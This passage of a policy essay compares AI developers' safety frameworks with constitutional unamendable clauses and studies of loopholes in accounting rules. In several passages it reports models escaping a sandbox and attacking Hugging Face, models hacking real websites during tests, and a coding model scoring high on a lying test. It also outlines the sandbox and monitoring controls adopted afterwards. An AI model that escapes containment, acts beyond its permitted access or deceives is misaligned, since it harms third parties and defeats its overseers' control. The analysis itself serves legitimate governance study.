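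The Midas Project, a watchdog group, read the requirement without the extra condition and accused OpenAI of breaking California's SB 53. The law requires large developers to follow their own frameworks, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, reported that the company said it was confident it had complied. Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, wrote that the documents did not look ambiguous to him. The state attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

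The critics have the better reading, because the drafters wrote one condition into the safeguards list, "for large-scale internal deployment," and could have added others the same way. OpenAI's interpretation is still possible, which is why the case is instructive. The company announced the narrower meaning in the document that accompanied the model, so it had already acted on its interpretation when outsiders first learned of the question.

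OpenAI also used different standards of proof for the two capabilities. It treated the model as High in cybersecurity because it could not rule out that the model had reached that level. It treated long-range autonomy as absent because it had no evidence of it, while admitting that it had no robust way to measure this capability and relied on proxy tests. In the same system card, OpenAI reported that a US government testing body had watched the model make progress on cyber tasks over tens of hours. That falls short of the framework's definition of long-range autonomy, but it would have made a "cannot rule out" finding easy to defend.

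**The "Critical" threshold.** In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and attacked the company Hugging Face. For a model at the Critical level in cybersecurity, the framework's instruction is to "halt further development" until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards. A model reaches that level in either of two ways:

- It can find and build working exploits for unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many hardened, critical systems without human intervention.
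- It can devise and carry out new attack strategies from start to finish against hardened targets, "given only a high level desired goal".

Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has*, quoted several critics who thought the models had qualified. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, called this the plain reading, because the models had worked alone over a weekend and combined several unknown flaws. He conceded that "of all severity levels" might require more serious exploits than the models had used, such as ones that take control of the core of an operating system.

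His concession affects only the first definition. The second does not mention severity, and the dispute would be over whether Hugging Face was a hardened target, whether the strategy was new, and how much the models had been told. When Nolan asked whether the models met the threshold, OpenAI did not answer and pointed to a review in progress. In September it announced that Astra was its first model to reach Critical, which implied that GPT-5.6 Sol, the released model involved in July, had not.

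A developer could also read the instruction narrowly and argue that the halt ends once it has *specified* safeguards on paper. Elsewhere in the framework, OpenAI requires that safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk during development. A reviewer who read the whole document would therefore reject the argument, but one who looked only at the listed sentence might have to accept it.

Other developers have relied on similar distinctions. Gallagher reports in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that xAI's framework barred the release of any model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week after publishing this rule, xAI released a coding model that scored 71.9 percent, and said the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. Google published no new risk evaluations when it released a much stronger version of its "Deep Think" mode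 in February 2026, because it considered the mode part of an existing model. A spokesperson later said Google had run additional safety evaluations before the launch. Gallagher writes for the Midas Project, which campaigns on these issues, but her broader complaint that no independent body can settle such a disagreement before a model ships is hard to dispute.

### Changing the text just before it would bind

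Besides redefining "candidate", Indira Gandhi's government amended the constitution before the Supreme Court was due to hear her appeal on 11 August 1975. Parliament passed the Thirty-ninth Amendment on 7 and 8 August, enough state legislatures ratified it on the 9th, and the president signed it on the 10th. The amendment declared her election valid and removed disputes over a prime minister's election from the courts.

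In November the Court struck down the clause that validated her election, but the judges gave different reasons. Khanna relied on the principle of free and fair elections. Chief Justice Ray rejected that ground and objected instead that Parliament had decided one particular dispute without applying any law to it. Someone drafting a list of unamendable provisions in 1950 would probably not have thought to forbid Parliament from declaring a named politician the winner of a lawsuit.

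Anthropic made a smaller change in May 2025. Its policy required ASL-3 security against the theft of weights (the numbers that encode what a model has learned) for models above a certain capability threshold. Version 2.2, in effect from 14 May, no longer required this security to stop "sophisticated insiders", a term that covered staff with access to systems that process model weights. On 22 May Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model under ASL-3 protections.

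Anthropic regarded the change as minor. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, criticised the company for weakening the requirement at the last minute so that it could meet it, and pointed out that outsiders could not tell how many employees had such access. Both may have a point. A company often learns that a requirement is unrealistic only when it tries to comply, which is also when it has the strongest commercial reason to weaken it. Outsiders cannot easily tell which motive led to a revision. Stelling and colleagues note that unexplained revisions are most troubling when they are made close to a major deployment decision.

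The Twenty-seventh Amendment to the United States Constitution addresses a similar conflict of interest by delaying any change in the pay of members of Congress until after the next House election. A framework could likewise provide that a weakened safeguard never applies to a model already in training. Under that rule, Anthropic could have changed its security standard in May 2025, but only for the successors of Claude Opus 4.

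A developer can also plan the revision from the start. In its 2025 framework, OpenAI wrote that it had no models at the Critical level and expected to update the document again before it had one. That may be prudent, since nobody knew what such a model would need. But anyone who trusted the promise to halt development was relying on text that the company expected to revise before the promise could apply.

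### What accounting experiments found

Accountants have long debated whether precise rules encourage evasion and, unlike constitutional lawyers, have tested the question in experiments. The standard example is leasing. Under the older American rules, a company had to record a lease as a debt on its balance sheet if, among other tests, the lease covered at least 75 percent of the asset's useful life or the payments were worth at least 90 percent of its value. A company could keep the debt off its balance sheet by signing a lease for 74 percent of the asset's useful life, as long as the lease met none of the other tests. The equivalent test in international standards was whether the lease covered the "major part" of the asset's life, with no fixed percentage.

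*Principles-Based versus Rules-Based Accounting Standards* (Agoglia, Doupnik and Tsakumis, 2011) reports two experiments in which experienced financial executives classified a lease under either a precise standard or a general one. Executives who applied the general standard were less likely to choose the aggressive treatment, which kept the lease off the balance sheet.

The researchers traced part of this difference to the executives' concern that regulators or courts might second-guess them. A strong audit committee appears to have mattered more under the precise standard, where executives were otherwise more willing to exploit the line it drew. The executives made hypothetical decisions about one kind of transaction, so the effect may be larger or smaller in other fields.

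The result favours general commitments, but only if someone with power is likely to question how a company applies them. American executives face securities regulators and shareholder lawsuits. A developer that interprets its own framework is much less likely to be challenged, although SB 53 has added some legal risk.

A survey of auditors suggests that general standards are also evaded, but in a different way from precise ones. In *Evidence from Auditors about Managers' and Auditors' Earnings Management Decisions*, Nelson, Elliott and Tarpley (2002) asked 253 auditors at a large firm to describe clients' attempts to manipulate reported earnings, and collected 515 cases. When a standard was precise, managers tended to design transactions that just complied with it, but when it was imprecise, they tended to leave the transaction alone and argue for a favourable interpretation. Auditors were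 less likely to demand a correction in both of these situations.

Tighter wording may shift loophole-seeking from the text to the evidence. *The Ability of Professional Standards to Mitigate Aggressive Reporting* (Cuccia, Hackenbrack and Nelson, 1995) reports an experiment in which tax practitioners with a reason to please a client took advantage of vague wording in their professional standard. Under a stricter, less vague standard, they interpreted the evidence more generously instead. A developer with a precise threshold could do the same by choosing which tests to run and how to interpret them, so a reviewer would need access to the test results as well as the wording of the commitment.

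### Whether an implied core closes the loopholes

Supporters of an implied core argue that if there is no list of protected commitments, nobody can plan a way around it. Their strongest evidence comes from India, where the Supreme Court, without a list, could reject both the Thirty-ninth Amendment's validation of one election and the unlimited use of the Ninth Schedule, though neither had changed the text of a fundamental right.

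But the same doctrine let Parliament redefine "candidate". A written list also does not prevent judges from asking what a provision is for. Germany's list omits home privacy, but in 2004 the Constitutional Court protected a core of private conversation in the home by reasoning from human dignity. Russia's list failed partly because the country's Constitutional Court considered it enough that the protected chapters had not changed. The most important factors in these cases were whether the reviewer considered a change's effect as well as its wording, and whether it was independent enough to act on what it found.

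One advantage of an implied core is that a commitment's absence from a list doesn't show that it can be amended. The majority in Klass could argue that the drafters had left access to the courts off the list. A developer whose closed list omitted outside testing could make the same argument for changing that testing, and it would be a good one. Under an implied core, the developer would have to show that the framework still works without the testing.

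The implied core also gives the developer more room to argue. Google DeepMind could say of its research threshold that having thresholds is basic and the exact number is a detail. That argument would probably succeed under India's identity test, because the document is still recognisably a safety framework. The width test is more demanding, because a reviewer would ask what still prevents the company from denying that a model has crossed the threshold. After the revision, very little does, beyond the company's own judgement of what is "substantial".

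A reviewer would also have to consider the revision as a whole. Dropping the number might be acceptable if named councils still decided, or if safety cases still had to be updated, but Version 3.0 loosened all three at once.

The harder problem is that the developer interprets its commitments, and acts on that interpretation, before anyone can review it. India's Supreme Court could annul the validation of an election months later with full effect. But if a reviewer had rejected OpenAI's reading of its framework in March 2026, staff would already have been using GPT-5.3-Codex for weeks without the disputed safeguards.

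Courts often read unclear contract terms against the party that drafted them. A framework could similarly require the company to follow the stricter of two reasonable readings until the reviewer decides. Under that rule, OpenAI would have had to add the misalignment safeguards or ask for a ruling before using the model at scale. The rule would help whether the core is enumerated or implied, but it would not strengthen a sentence saying only that the company "may" act, and it would give developers a reason to write more such sentences.

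## Outdated beliefs: when a protected commitment rests on an assumption that has failed

A protected core that stops a developer from seeking loopholes can also stop it from correcting its mistakes. In October 2024, for example, Anthropic stopped requiring a full round of tests after every three months of improvements to a model, because the schedule left teams too little time to design better tests. If that schedule had been unamendable, the company would have had to keep running tests it thought were worse. Some writers have concluded from similar problems in constitutional law that nothing should be unamendable.

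### The case against any unamendable core

Thomas Jefferson argued in a letter to James Madison in September 1789 that "the earth belongs in usufruct to the living", meaning that each generation may use it but does not own it, so the dead have no authority over it. He calculated from mortality tables that half the adults alive at any moment would be dead in about 19 years, and proposed that every law and constitution lapse after that time. He thought a power of repeal was not enough, because factions and procedures can stop a majority from using it. An unamendable clause is worse on this view, since no one can repeal it.

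Madison replied that the living also inherit the benefits of what earlier generations did, and that people's rights and property would become insecure each time the laws lapsed. His second point resembles the complaint that people had relied on Anthropic's promises.

In *Democracy and Legal Change* (2007), the political theorist Melissa Schwartzberg objects to unamendable clauses because lawmakers make mistakes, and she argues that being able to correct them is one of the strengths of democracy. She also argues that the law still changes under such clauses, but through courts reinterpreting the protected words rather than legislatures amending them.

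Ancient Athens made the kind of mistake she has in mind. Thucydides records that in 431 BC the Athenians set aside a thousand talents of silver and made it a capital crime to propose spending it on anything except defence against a naval attack on the city. In 412, after they had lost a fleet in Sicily and an important ally had revolted, they cancelled the penalty and used the silver to man more ships. The rule had protected the reserve for 19 years, but its drafters had planned for only one kind of emergency.

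In *Constitutional Handcuffs* (2010), the constitutional scholar Richard Albert argues that unamendable clauses take away the people's democratic right to decide how they are governed. He would replace them with a very demanding amendment procedure, which would still mark a provision as fundamental.

Jefferson's and Albert's arguments are much weaker when applied to a company. Nobody has a democratic right to amend Anthropic's policy, and its first version is only three years old, much less than a generation. Schwartzberg's argument is somewhat stronger, because knowledge about AI systems changes much faster than knowledge about how to run a state.

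### Portugal's list

Portugal's 1976 constitution contained a list of unamendable principles that went out of date. Army officers overthrew a long dictatorship in April 1974, and in March 1975 the revolutionary government nationalised the banks and insurers, many of which belonged to a few families close to the old regime. Shortly before a constituent assembly was elected that April, the main parties signed a pact with the Armed Forces Movement that committed them to some of its socialist aims.

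Article 290 of the new constitution listed fifteen things that every revision had to respect. Many, such as republican government, civil liberties and independent courts, would have looked familiar in Germany. But the list also included democratic planning of the economy and collective ownership of the main means of production, land and natural resources. Another article declared the nationalisations irreversible.

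The drafters believed that public ownership would protect the new democracy from the old economic elite and serve the country better. Over the next decade many state companies lost money, and Portugal borrowed twice from the International Monetary Fund. In 1986 it joined the European Economic Community, a group of market economies. By then the government had allowed new private banks to open alongside the nationalised ones, without changing the list.

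The centre-right Social Democrats won a majority in 1987 and agreed with the Socialists on a revision, which gave them the necessary two thirds. In 1989 parliament removed the irreversibility of the nationalisations and replaced the item on collective ownership with one on the coexistence of public, private and cooperative ownership. Nothing in the list protected the list itself, so parliament could amend it. Some jurists considered this legitimate and others a fraud on the constitution, but no court stopped it.

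Portugal could drop its outdated commitment because Article 290 did not protect itself from amendment, a gap that German lawyers have closed in their own constitution by interpretation. If Article 290 had protected itself, Portugal would have had to adopt a new constitution, ignore the old one or keep an economic model that two thirds of its parliament rejected.

The items on elections, courts and civil liberties are still in the list. They protect how a country finds and corrects its mistakes, while the economic items settled a question on which voters later changed their minds. It is less clear whether experience had shown the economic belief to be false. The losses of state companies were evidence against it, but the Communists still opposed the change, and financial results cannot determine how much power private owners should have.

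### Anthropic's promise to pause

The first version of Anthropic's policy tied each dangerous capability to matching safeguards, with a pause as the fallback. When Anthropic dropped the pause in February 2026, it gave three main reasons:

- **Ambiguous thresholds.** The company had expected clear signals that a model had crossed a line. Its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low. But a large laboratory trial did not show that the risk was high either.
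- **Little government action.** The company had hoped its thresholds would help to persuade governments and rivals to act. Policy had instead moved towards competitiveness and economic growth.
- **Safeguards beyond one company's reach.** The research institute RAND calls its highest security standard, designed to stop the most capable state hackers, "currently not possible".

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) also argues that if a careful developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. The policy acknowledges that this situation "has not yet arisen".

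The old promise always had an escape clause, whose history GovAI traces in a footnote. At first Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", for example if a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. Version 2.0 let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival had crossed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protections. Anthropic would then also have to make the case for regulation to the US government.

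Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite at Anthropic, defended it in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He argues that a rigid commitment makes it harder to do the wrong thing if its drafters predicted the future well, and harder to do the right thing if they didn't. He has become more sceptical that anyone can predict it well enough.

His most important evidence is the old policy's effect inside the company. Declaring that a model had crossed one of the next thresholds could require a pause, so he felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that it had not. He does not think the company made unreasonable decisions, but he wanted to remove the pressure. Teams preparing for the next level of safeguards could either try long shots that would probably waste resources or make gradual improvements and hope that the requirement would not apply soon.

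Karnofsky does not rule out a future unilateral pause, but he doubts he could write down in advance when one would be right, because that depends on the politics of the moment and on how convincing the evidence is. He thinks a pause in early 2026 would have made Anthropic look alarmist and encouraged its rivals. He also disagrees that Anthropic should have waited until a model was about to cross a threshold, since a last-minute change would have sent a worse signal to other companies.

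Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund, writing for GovAI, reacted badly to the change at first, then became more positive. They still think it makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. They doubt that a Risk Report admitting to high risk would attract as much public scrutiny as breaking a promise to pause. They also fear that other companies will weaken their promises without publishing more in return.

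But they agree that the competitive problem is real, and they had already doubted that Anthropic would pause. If Anthropic had kept the promise and relied on the escape clause, it would have had a reason to understate how much risk its own models added. They preferred an openly explained change. They also thought Anthropic could have promised more in exchange, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or Board approval before releasing highly capable models.

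Anthropic still promises to delay development if it has a highly capable model, a clear lead over its competitors and no strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk. It makes a similar promise if all its relevant rivals can make such an argument and it cannot. Strict safeguards were the default in the old policy, with exceptions for competition, but the new policy has a weaker default and adds stricter safeguards in favourable conditions.

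If the promise had been unamendable, a reviewer applying the 2023 text would probably have rejected the wider escape clause in October 2024, 16 months before Anthropic dropped the pause. Until February 2026, the main harm to the company would have been the distorted planning that Karnofsky describes. After that, the harm could have been enormous. Karnofsky wrote that Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable probability of crossing the next thresholds within two years, and that he saw no plausible way to protect models from state-backed attackers in that time without a pause, potentially lasting years, or an equivalent slowdown.

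Anthropic would then have had to stop, deny that its model had crossed the threshold, or abandon the framework. Many of its critics would consider a long pause the intended result. An unamendable core would have made a pause more likely, but it would also have increased the pressure on the company to misjudge its own models.

Anthropic might not have made the same promise if it had been permanent. Karnofsky would have pushed for a "far less ambitious" first version if he had known how people would view later loosening. A less ambitious version would have had a drawback too, because he credits the original policy with defences against chemical and biological weapons misuse that Anthropic would not otherwise have built.

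### Persuasion

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, published in December 2023, tracked four kinds of dangerous capability, including persuasion. In April 2025 OpenAI moved persuasion out of the framework. It would instead address the risk through its rules on model behaviour, its restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and its investigations of misuse.

The same revision introduced five criteria for the capabilities that the framework tracks. The risk should be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. OpenAI did not specify in its announcement which criterion persuasion failed. The last is the most likely, since propaganda usually works gradually and governments and platforms can respond to it.

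OpenAI's change was a judgement about which policy should deal with persuasive models, and the company did not claim to have found that they were harmless. The change also removed a commercial constraint, because OpenAI's old ban on releasing models rated above "medium" had covered persuasion. The company had rated GPT-4o "medium" in that category in August 2024.

If the four categories had been unamendable, OpenAI would have had to keep testing for persuasion and hold back any model it rated "high". That could have become very expensive, because writing convincingly is useful in many ordinary tasks. But the company could still have asked to replace the ban on release with other safeguards, unless the ban was also unamendable.

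The subject returned a year later, when OpenAI listed "harmful manipulation" among the risks covered by its May 2026 compliance document, the Frontier Governance Framework. The EU's Code of Practice requires signatories to assess this risk. OpenAI can therefore drop the subject from its voluntary framework, but not from its compliance document while it remains bound by the Code.

### Anthropic's changing thresholds

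Anthropic has also changed several thresholds and testing rules because it no longer agreed with the assumptions behind them. The table lists examples from Anthropic's changelog.

| Version | Earlier rule | Later rule | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 (October 2024) | A model that can copy itself and adapt without human help triggers stricter safeguards | It triggers more testing | This ability, at the level first considered, does not need ASL-3 safeguards |
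| 2.0 (October 2024) | Tests must leave a sixfold safety margin before a threshold | Teams make informal estimates of how models will improve | The science of testing cannot yet support a precise margin |
| 3.3 (May 2026) | A simpler definition of help with novel chemical or biological weapons | The model can replace the scarce experts needed to develop them | The new wording better matches the threat |
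| 3.4 (July 2026) | The AI research threshold did not say what happens if progress is steady only because of AI tools | That situation does not cross the threshold | Steady progress may continue without speeding up |

The two changes from 2024 look like corrections of mistaken beliefs. If the 2023 rules could not have been amended, Anthropic would have had to apply stricter safeguards to models it did not consider dangerous in the relevant way, and to claim a precision that its tests lacked. Both would have taken time from more useful work, though neither would have been a disaster.

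The two changes from 2026 are more debatable. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the company's August report, thezvi (2026) accepts the new wording of the research threshold but finds it harder to parse. thezvi also warns that the weapons threshold now covers only one route to harm, which is a reasonable main scenario but might not be the only one.

The change to the research threshold has a further weakness. If AI tools doubled the rate of progress while shortages of chips or data halved it, overall progress would look steady and the model would not cross the threshold. If the shortages then ended, progress could speed up sharply before the company had prepared. Anthropic's argument depends on the slowdown continuing to cancel the acceleration, an assumption that may fail as earlier ones did.

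An unamendable core containing the February 2026 wording would probably have blocked this change or at least forced Anthropic to defend it. But that wording was unclear, and Anthropic had to explain in April that doubling "AI progress" meant doubling the growth in what AI systems can do, not the productivity of researchers. A reviewer bound by the February text could have chosen the other meaning and triggered the threshold much earlier than the company intended.

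### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI had assumed that it could safely test its models in isolated environments, or sandboxes, without closely monitoring every test. That assumption failed in July 2026, when its models escaped from a sandbox and attacked Hugging Face. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reported that OpenAI had not been monitoring the escaped model. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said it had underestimated what the model could do.

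Anthropic made a similar mistake. As thezvi points out, it did not notice that its models had gained internet access and hacked real websites during tests until it reviewed old records after OpenAI's disclosure.

In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced an approach that relies on a combination of monitoring, alignment (making models behave as intended) and security. OpenAI strengthened its sandboxes and designed its network controls so that one breach would not by itself give a model access to the internet. For models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, it also extended monitoring to all testing and reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding good results) that involves tools.

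OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses about 20 percent as much computing power as the activity it monitors. It also wrote that it needed a broader approach than its current Preparedness Framework. According to The Next Web, most of that framework dated from 2023.

If OpenAI had made a commitment to sandboxing unamendable in 2023, the core would not have prevented any of these improvements, because the company added safeguards and removed none. This suggests that entrenching an outdated belief does less harm if the belief was too optimistic. The developer can add protection without changing the core, although it may use its compliance with the old rule as an excuse for doing nothing more. If the belief was too pessimistic, or the safeguard was poorly targeted, the developer needs permission to remove something.

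Limited resources weaken this distinction, because a developer that has to maintain an obsolete safeguard may have less money and staff for a better one. Karnofsky worries, for example, that Anthropic's focus on preventing the theft of model weights led it to neglect more ordinary security work.

### A false belief or an unwelcome cost

Developers will describe almost any revision as a response to new knowledge. One check is whether the company would still want the change if keeping the commitment required no sacrifice. Anthropic would still have wanted better tests in October 2024, but its reasons for dropping the pause only partly pass this check.

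Anthropic learned that its thresholds were more ambiguous than it had expected. That would justify clearer thresholds or a rule for uncertain cases, but it need not lead the company to drop the pause. Anthropic already followed such a rule in practice, since it applied stricter safeguards in May 2025 without being sure they were necessary.

Anthropic says it already recognised in 2023 that one company probably could not meet some of the higher standards alone. It had hoped that governments would help. They did not, which was a disappointment, but Karnofsky writes that this news was "not very recent" by February 2026 and that the rewrite was mainly about fixing design flaws.

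Anthropic relied on the argument that a lone pause would make the world less safe, which was an untested forecast at the time. Karnofsky also predicted that no leading developer would pause or slow down significantly on its own because of this kind of policy. Six months later, OpenAI paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold. OpenAI cited the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that its Astra model had reached a threshold in its framework.

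This slowdown was far shorter than the years Karnofsky had in mind, and the incident may have mattered more than the framework. So it does not refute his prediction, but it shows that a developer can slow down alone without immediately abandoning its policy. Treating that prediction as an established fact in February 2026 would have been a mistake.

Karnofsky and his critics also disagree about what Anthropic originally promised. He never thought of a unilateral pause as a goal of such policies, and he accepts that Anthropic gave people the wrong impression. In his view, the company corrected a misleading document. People who relied on its plain wording think the company broke a promise because keeping it had become inconvenient.

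thezvi argues that even a genuine change of belief should not be enough in every case. On this view, companies should sometimes honour a threshold that they have come to think is foolish, because people under pressure to release a product are good at finding reasons to change the rules. But the post also accepts that rules which can never become more lenient can never be strict, and so asks for a higher bar instead of an absolute one.

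A reviewer could apply this by requiring the company to show which assumption had failed and what evidence had refuted it. The burden of keeping the commitment would not count as evidence. That test would have let Anthropic change its testing schedule, but would probably have stopped it from dropping its pause commitment in February 2026. A defender of the company would object that an extreme burden is relevant too, since a commitment that bankrupts a careful developer might make the world less safe. The reviewer would then have to judge a forecast about the whole industry, which is what experts disagree about most.

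### Implied cores can freeze beliefs too

Even without a list, an implied core can become outdated through the reviewer's decisions. In India only the Supreme Court can reverse its finding that a feature is basic, and it has sometimes reversed itself quickly. *Golaknath* put even the right to property beyond Parliament's reach, and the Court overruled it six years later. Portugal took 13 years to remove a comparable economic commitment from its list of protected commitments.

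India also dealt with socialism without revising its constitution. The Court had described socialism as a basic feature in 1997, although the government had been opening up the economy since 1991. In *Balram Singh v. Union of India* (2024), the judges explained that "socialist" in the Preamble commits India to being a welfare state, not to any particular economic policy. Private business could therefore grow while the word remained. Schwartzberg predicted this kind of change, made by judges through interpretation.

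The reviewer may also refuse to change its mind, as the Court did in 2015 when it kept the judges' leading role in appointments. That role came from the Court's own earlier ruling, which Parliament could not correct by amendment.

By analogy, a reviewer reading the first version of Anthropic's policy in 2023 might have concluded that fixed lists of controls were basic, and so protected from amendment, because they gave each safety level its content. The company later decided that such lists were too rigid. If the policy had enumerated its protected commitments, the company could at least have seen whether the lists were among them. If the protected core had been implied, the company would have had to persuade the reviewer to reverse itself, mostly with the company's own evidence. An independent reviewer would have good reasons to distrust that evidence, while a reviewer that wanted to please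 the company could easily accept it and abandon the core.

The framework could let another body overrule an outdated finding, but that body would then control the core. If the Board had this power, the core would no longer bind it.

### Protecting aims and leaving methods open

Drafters can try to avoid the problem by protecting a commitment's purpose and letting the developer change how it pursues that purpose. Article 79(3) works partly in this way, since "human dignity" and "democratic" do not specify particular laws. Portugal's drafters could similarly have protected democracy from concentrated economic power without requiring collective ownership.

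Developers have already moved in this direction, though they can still amend the aims. OpenAI's 2025 framework requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before the company releases a model with High capability. Anthropic changed its ASL-3 requirements in 2024 from specific measures to the results they should achieve. Its industry recommendations now ask developers for a strong argument that their systems are safe.

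A commitment that protects a general aim is less precise. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical post, calls the standard for High capability "super vague" and argues that nobody can judge a level of security from such general principles. Anthropic acknowledges the same problem in its own approach, writing that one developer's idea of good risk assessment "may be very different from another's". A reviewer could reject a revision that deleted the aim, but would find it hard to show that a weaker safeguard no longer "sufficiently" served it.

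The table compares commitments at three levels of detail. The last column is a judgement by analogy, since no reviewer existed.

| Commitment | What happened to it | What a reviewer could have rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce catastrophic risk from AI | Still an aim of Anthropic's policy | Almost nothing |
| Do not train or deploy a dangerous model unless safeguards keep its risk acceptable | Dropped in February 2026, after 29 months | The removal of the pause |
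| Test fully after every three months of improvements | Changed in October 2024, after 13 months | A longer interval |

The middle row shows a limit of protecting aims rather than methods. The pause was closer to an aim than to a method, because it did not specify which safeguards to use. Anthropic still came to reject the assumption behind it, that each developer should keep the risk from its own models acceptable whatever others do, and in version 3.0 replaced it with a focus on the risk from the whole industry. Protecting aims would therefore have caused the same conflict as protecting the promise itself, unless the drafters had chosen an aim general enough to allow both versions.

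A core could protect a method more lightly than an aim, for example:

> The company may replace a method listed here if the reviewer finds, from evidence the company provides, that the new method serves the stated aim at least as well. Until then the listed method remains in force.

Under this clause, Anthropic could have moved from quarterly to six-monthly testing by showing that the new tests found more problems. OpenAI could have moved persuasion to another policy by showing that the other policy controlled the risk as well as the framework did. The comparison would be much harder for a pause, because no other safeguard does the same thing.

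Drafters could also record the main assumption behind each protected commitment. For example, Anthropic could have written beside its pause commitment that it assumed tests could show whether a model had crossed a threshold. A later reviewer could then have checked whether that assumption had failed and, if so, whether the failure justified the change. But a company could abuse this by recording an assumption that was likely to fail, such as "other developers will adopt similar safeguards", which would turn a permanent promise into a temporary one. A reviewer should therefore approve the assumptions together with the commitments, before either takes effect.

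## Combining a written list with a reviewer

A clause that lets a company replace one method with another "at least as good" needs both a written text and someone who can judge whether the new method qualifies. Several countries have come to combine a written list with review by judges. In some, courts enlarged a list that the drafters had meant to be narrow. In Bangladesh, Parliament wrote a list after judges had already inferred an unamendable core.

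### Courts that found more than the list named

Turkey's 1982 constitution lists the provisions that cannot be amended. Article 4 forbids parliament to amend the first three articles or even to propose amending them, and Article 2 describes the republic as democratic, secular and social. The drafters also tried to keep the Constitutional Court from adding to the list. In 1971 parliament had taken away the court's power to review the substance of amendments, as Tiwari (2025) notes in *The Purposive Entrenchment of Constitutional Identity*, but the judges kept annulling amendments in the 1970s. Article 148 of the new constitution therefore lets them check only whether an amendment had enough votes, at the proposal stage and at the end, and whether parliament held the two required debates.

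In February 2008 about three quarters of the members of parliament voted to amend the articles on equality and education, which were outside the protected three, so that universities could no longer turn away women who wore headscarves. In June the court annulled the change by nine votes to two. The judges reasoned that it would in effect alter the secular republic of Article 2, that parliament could not validly propose such a change, and that an invalid proposal was a defect of form. This let them annul an amendment for its content, although they were limited to reviewing its form. The list protected secularism but did not connect it to what students wear. Universities largely stopped enforcing the ban from about 2010, without any amendment.

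Article 9(2) of the Czech constitution protects only one broad category from amendment, "the essential requirements for a democratic state governed by the rule of law". When the government fell in March 2009, the main parties agreed to hold an early election that October. The constitution allowed early dissolution only in a few situations, none of which applied, so parliament passed a one-off constitutional act that shortened its own term. It had done the same in 1998 without trouble. But a deputy, Miloš Melčák, complained that he had been elected for four years, and in September, about a month before polling day, the Constitutional Court annulled the act.

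The Czech court objected that constitutional rules have to be general, and parliament had used a constitutional amendment to decide a single case. Chief Justice Ray of India had objected to the validation of Indira Gandhi's election on nearly the same ground. But Gandhi's amendment protected her from a court, while the Czech one would have brought an election forward. A reviewer who applies an abstract clause strictly can therefore block a change that most people would call harmless.

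Article 139 of Italy's constitution protects only the "republican form" of the state from amendment. In 1988, in a case about the immunity of provincial councillors in South Tyrol, the Constitutional Court declared that the constitution also contains supreme principles that no constitutional law may subvert, including some that the text never names as limits, but it dismissed the challenge as inadmissible. Benin's list is also short, covering the republican form, the secular state and the national territory, but its court went further. In 2006 it annulled an amendment by which members of parliament had extended their own terms from four years to five, relying on the "national consensus" behind the constitution.

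According to Sijoria's *Unconstitutional Constitutional Amendment*, Dietrich Conrad said in his 1965 lecture that Germany's eternity clause only makes explicit a limit that exists anyway. If Conrad is right, every list is open to additions, whatever its drafters intended. The German court has not gone that far, since it accepts that the right to asylum is not on the list. A developer therefore cannot predict from the form of a list how a reviewer will treat it. The developer should state in the text whether the reviewer may add to the list.

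### Bangladesh: a list written by the amenders

Bangladesh's unamendable core was at first implied. Its Supreme Court adopted India's doctrine in 1989, when it struck down an amendment that split the High Court Division, the court's lower chamber, into regional benches. According to an essay in The Daily Star, the judges held that Parliament could still amend provisions as long as the basic features survived.

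In June 2011 Bangladesh's Parliament, then controlled by Sheikh Hasina's Awami League, added Article 7B to the constitution. The article barred Parliament from amending the Preamble, every article of Parts I and II, and the fundamental rights in Part III (subject to the rules on emergencies) "by way of insertion, modification, substitution, repeal or by any other means". It gave the same protection to "the provisions of articles relating to the basic structures of the Constitution", without listing them. According to Sarker's *From Fortress to Forums*, the named provisions made up almost a third of the constitution.

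A list that long was bound to include provisions that did not belong in it. The same amendment added an article to Part I requiring the display of a portrait of Sheikh Mujibur Rahman, the country's founding leader and Hasina's father. Because that article was in Part I, Article 7B made it unamendable too. Tiwari objects mainly that the clause shut out judicial review and stripped future parliaments of their power to amend, but also criticises it for freezing provisions instead of protecting values. The Indian doctrine lets a parliament reword the article on equality, perhaps for the better, as long as equality survives, whereas Article 7B prohibited any change to the wording.

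The drafting was also careless. Article 7B was written to override Article 142, which contains the amending power, but Article 142 was written to override anything in the constitution. Sarker describes another gap that other scholars had noticed. The clause protected the articles in the three Parts but not the Parts themselves, so a government could have added a new article there, and the clause would arguably have made it unamendable as soon as it was added. One commentator called this a constitutional black hole.

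The clause's open-ended wording mattered in one major case. In 2014 Parliament restored a provision from the original constitution that let it remove judges by a two-thirds vote. The provision lay outside the three named Parts, but the Supreme Court treated judicial independence as a basic structure and relied on Article 7B, which Parliament itself had written, to annul the amendment. I-CONnect's *Abusive Originalism and the Paradox of the Unconstitutional Original Provision* describes how the court confirmed the result in October 2024.

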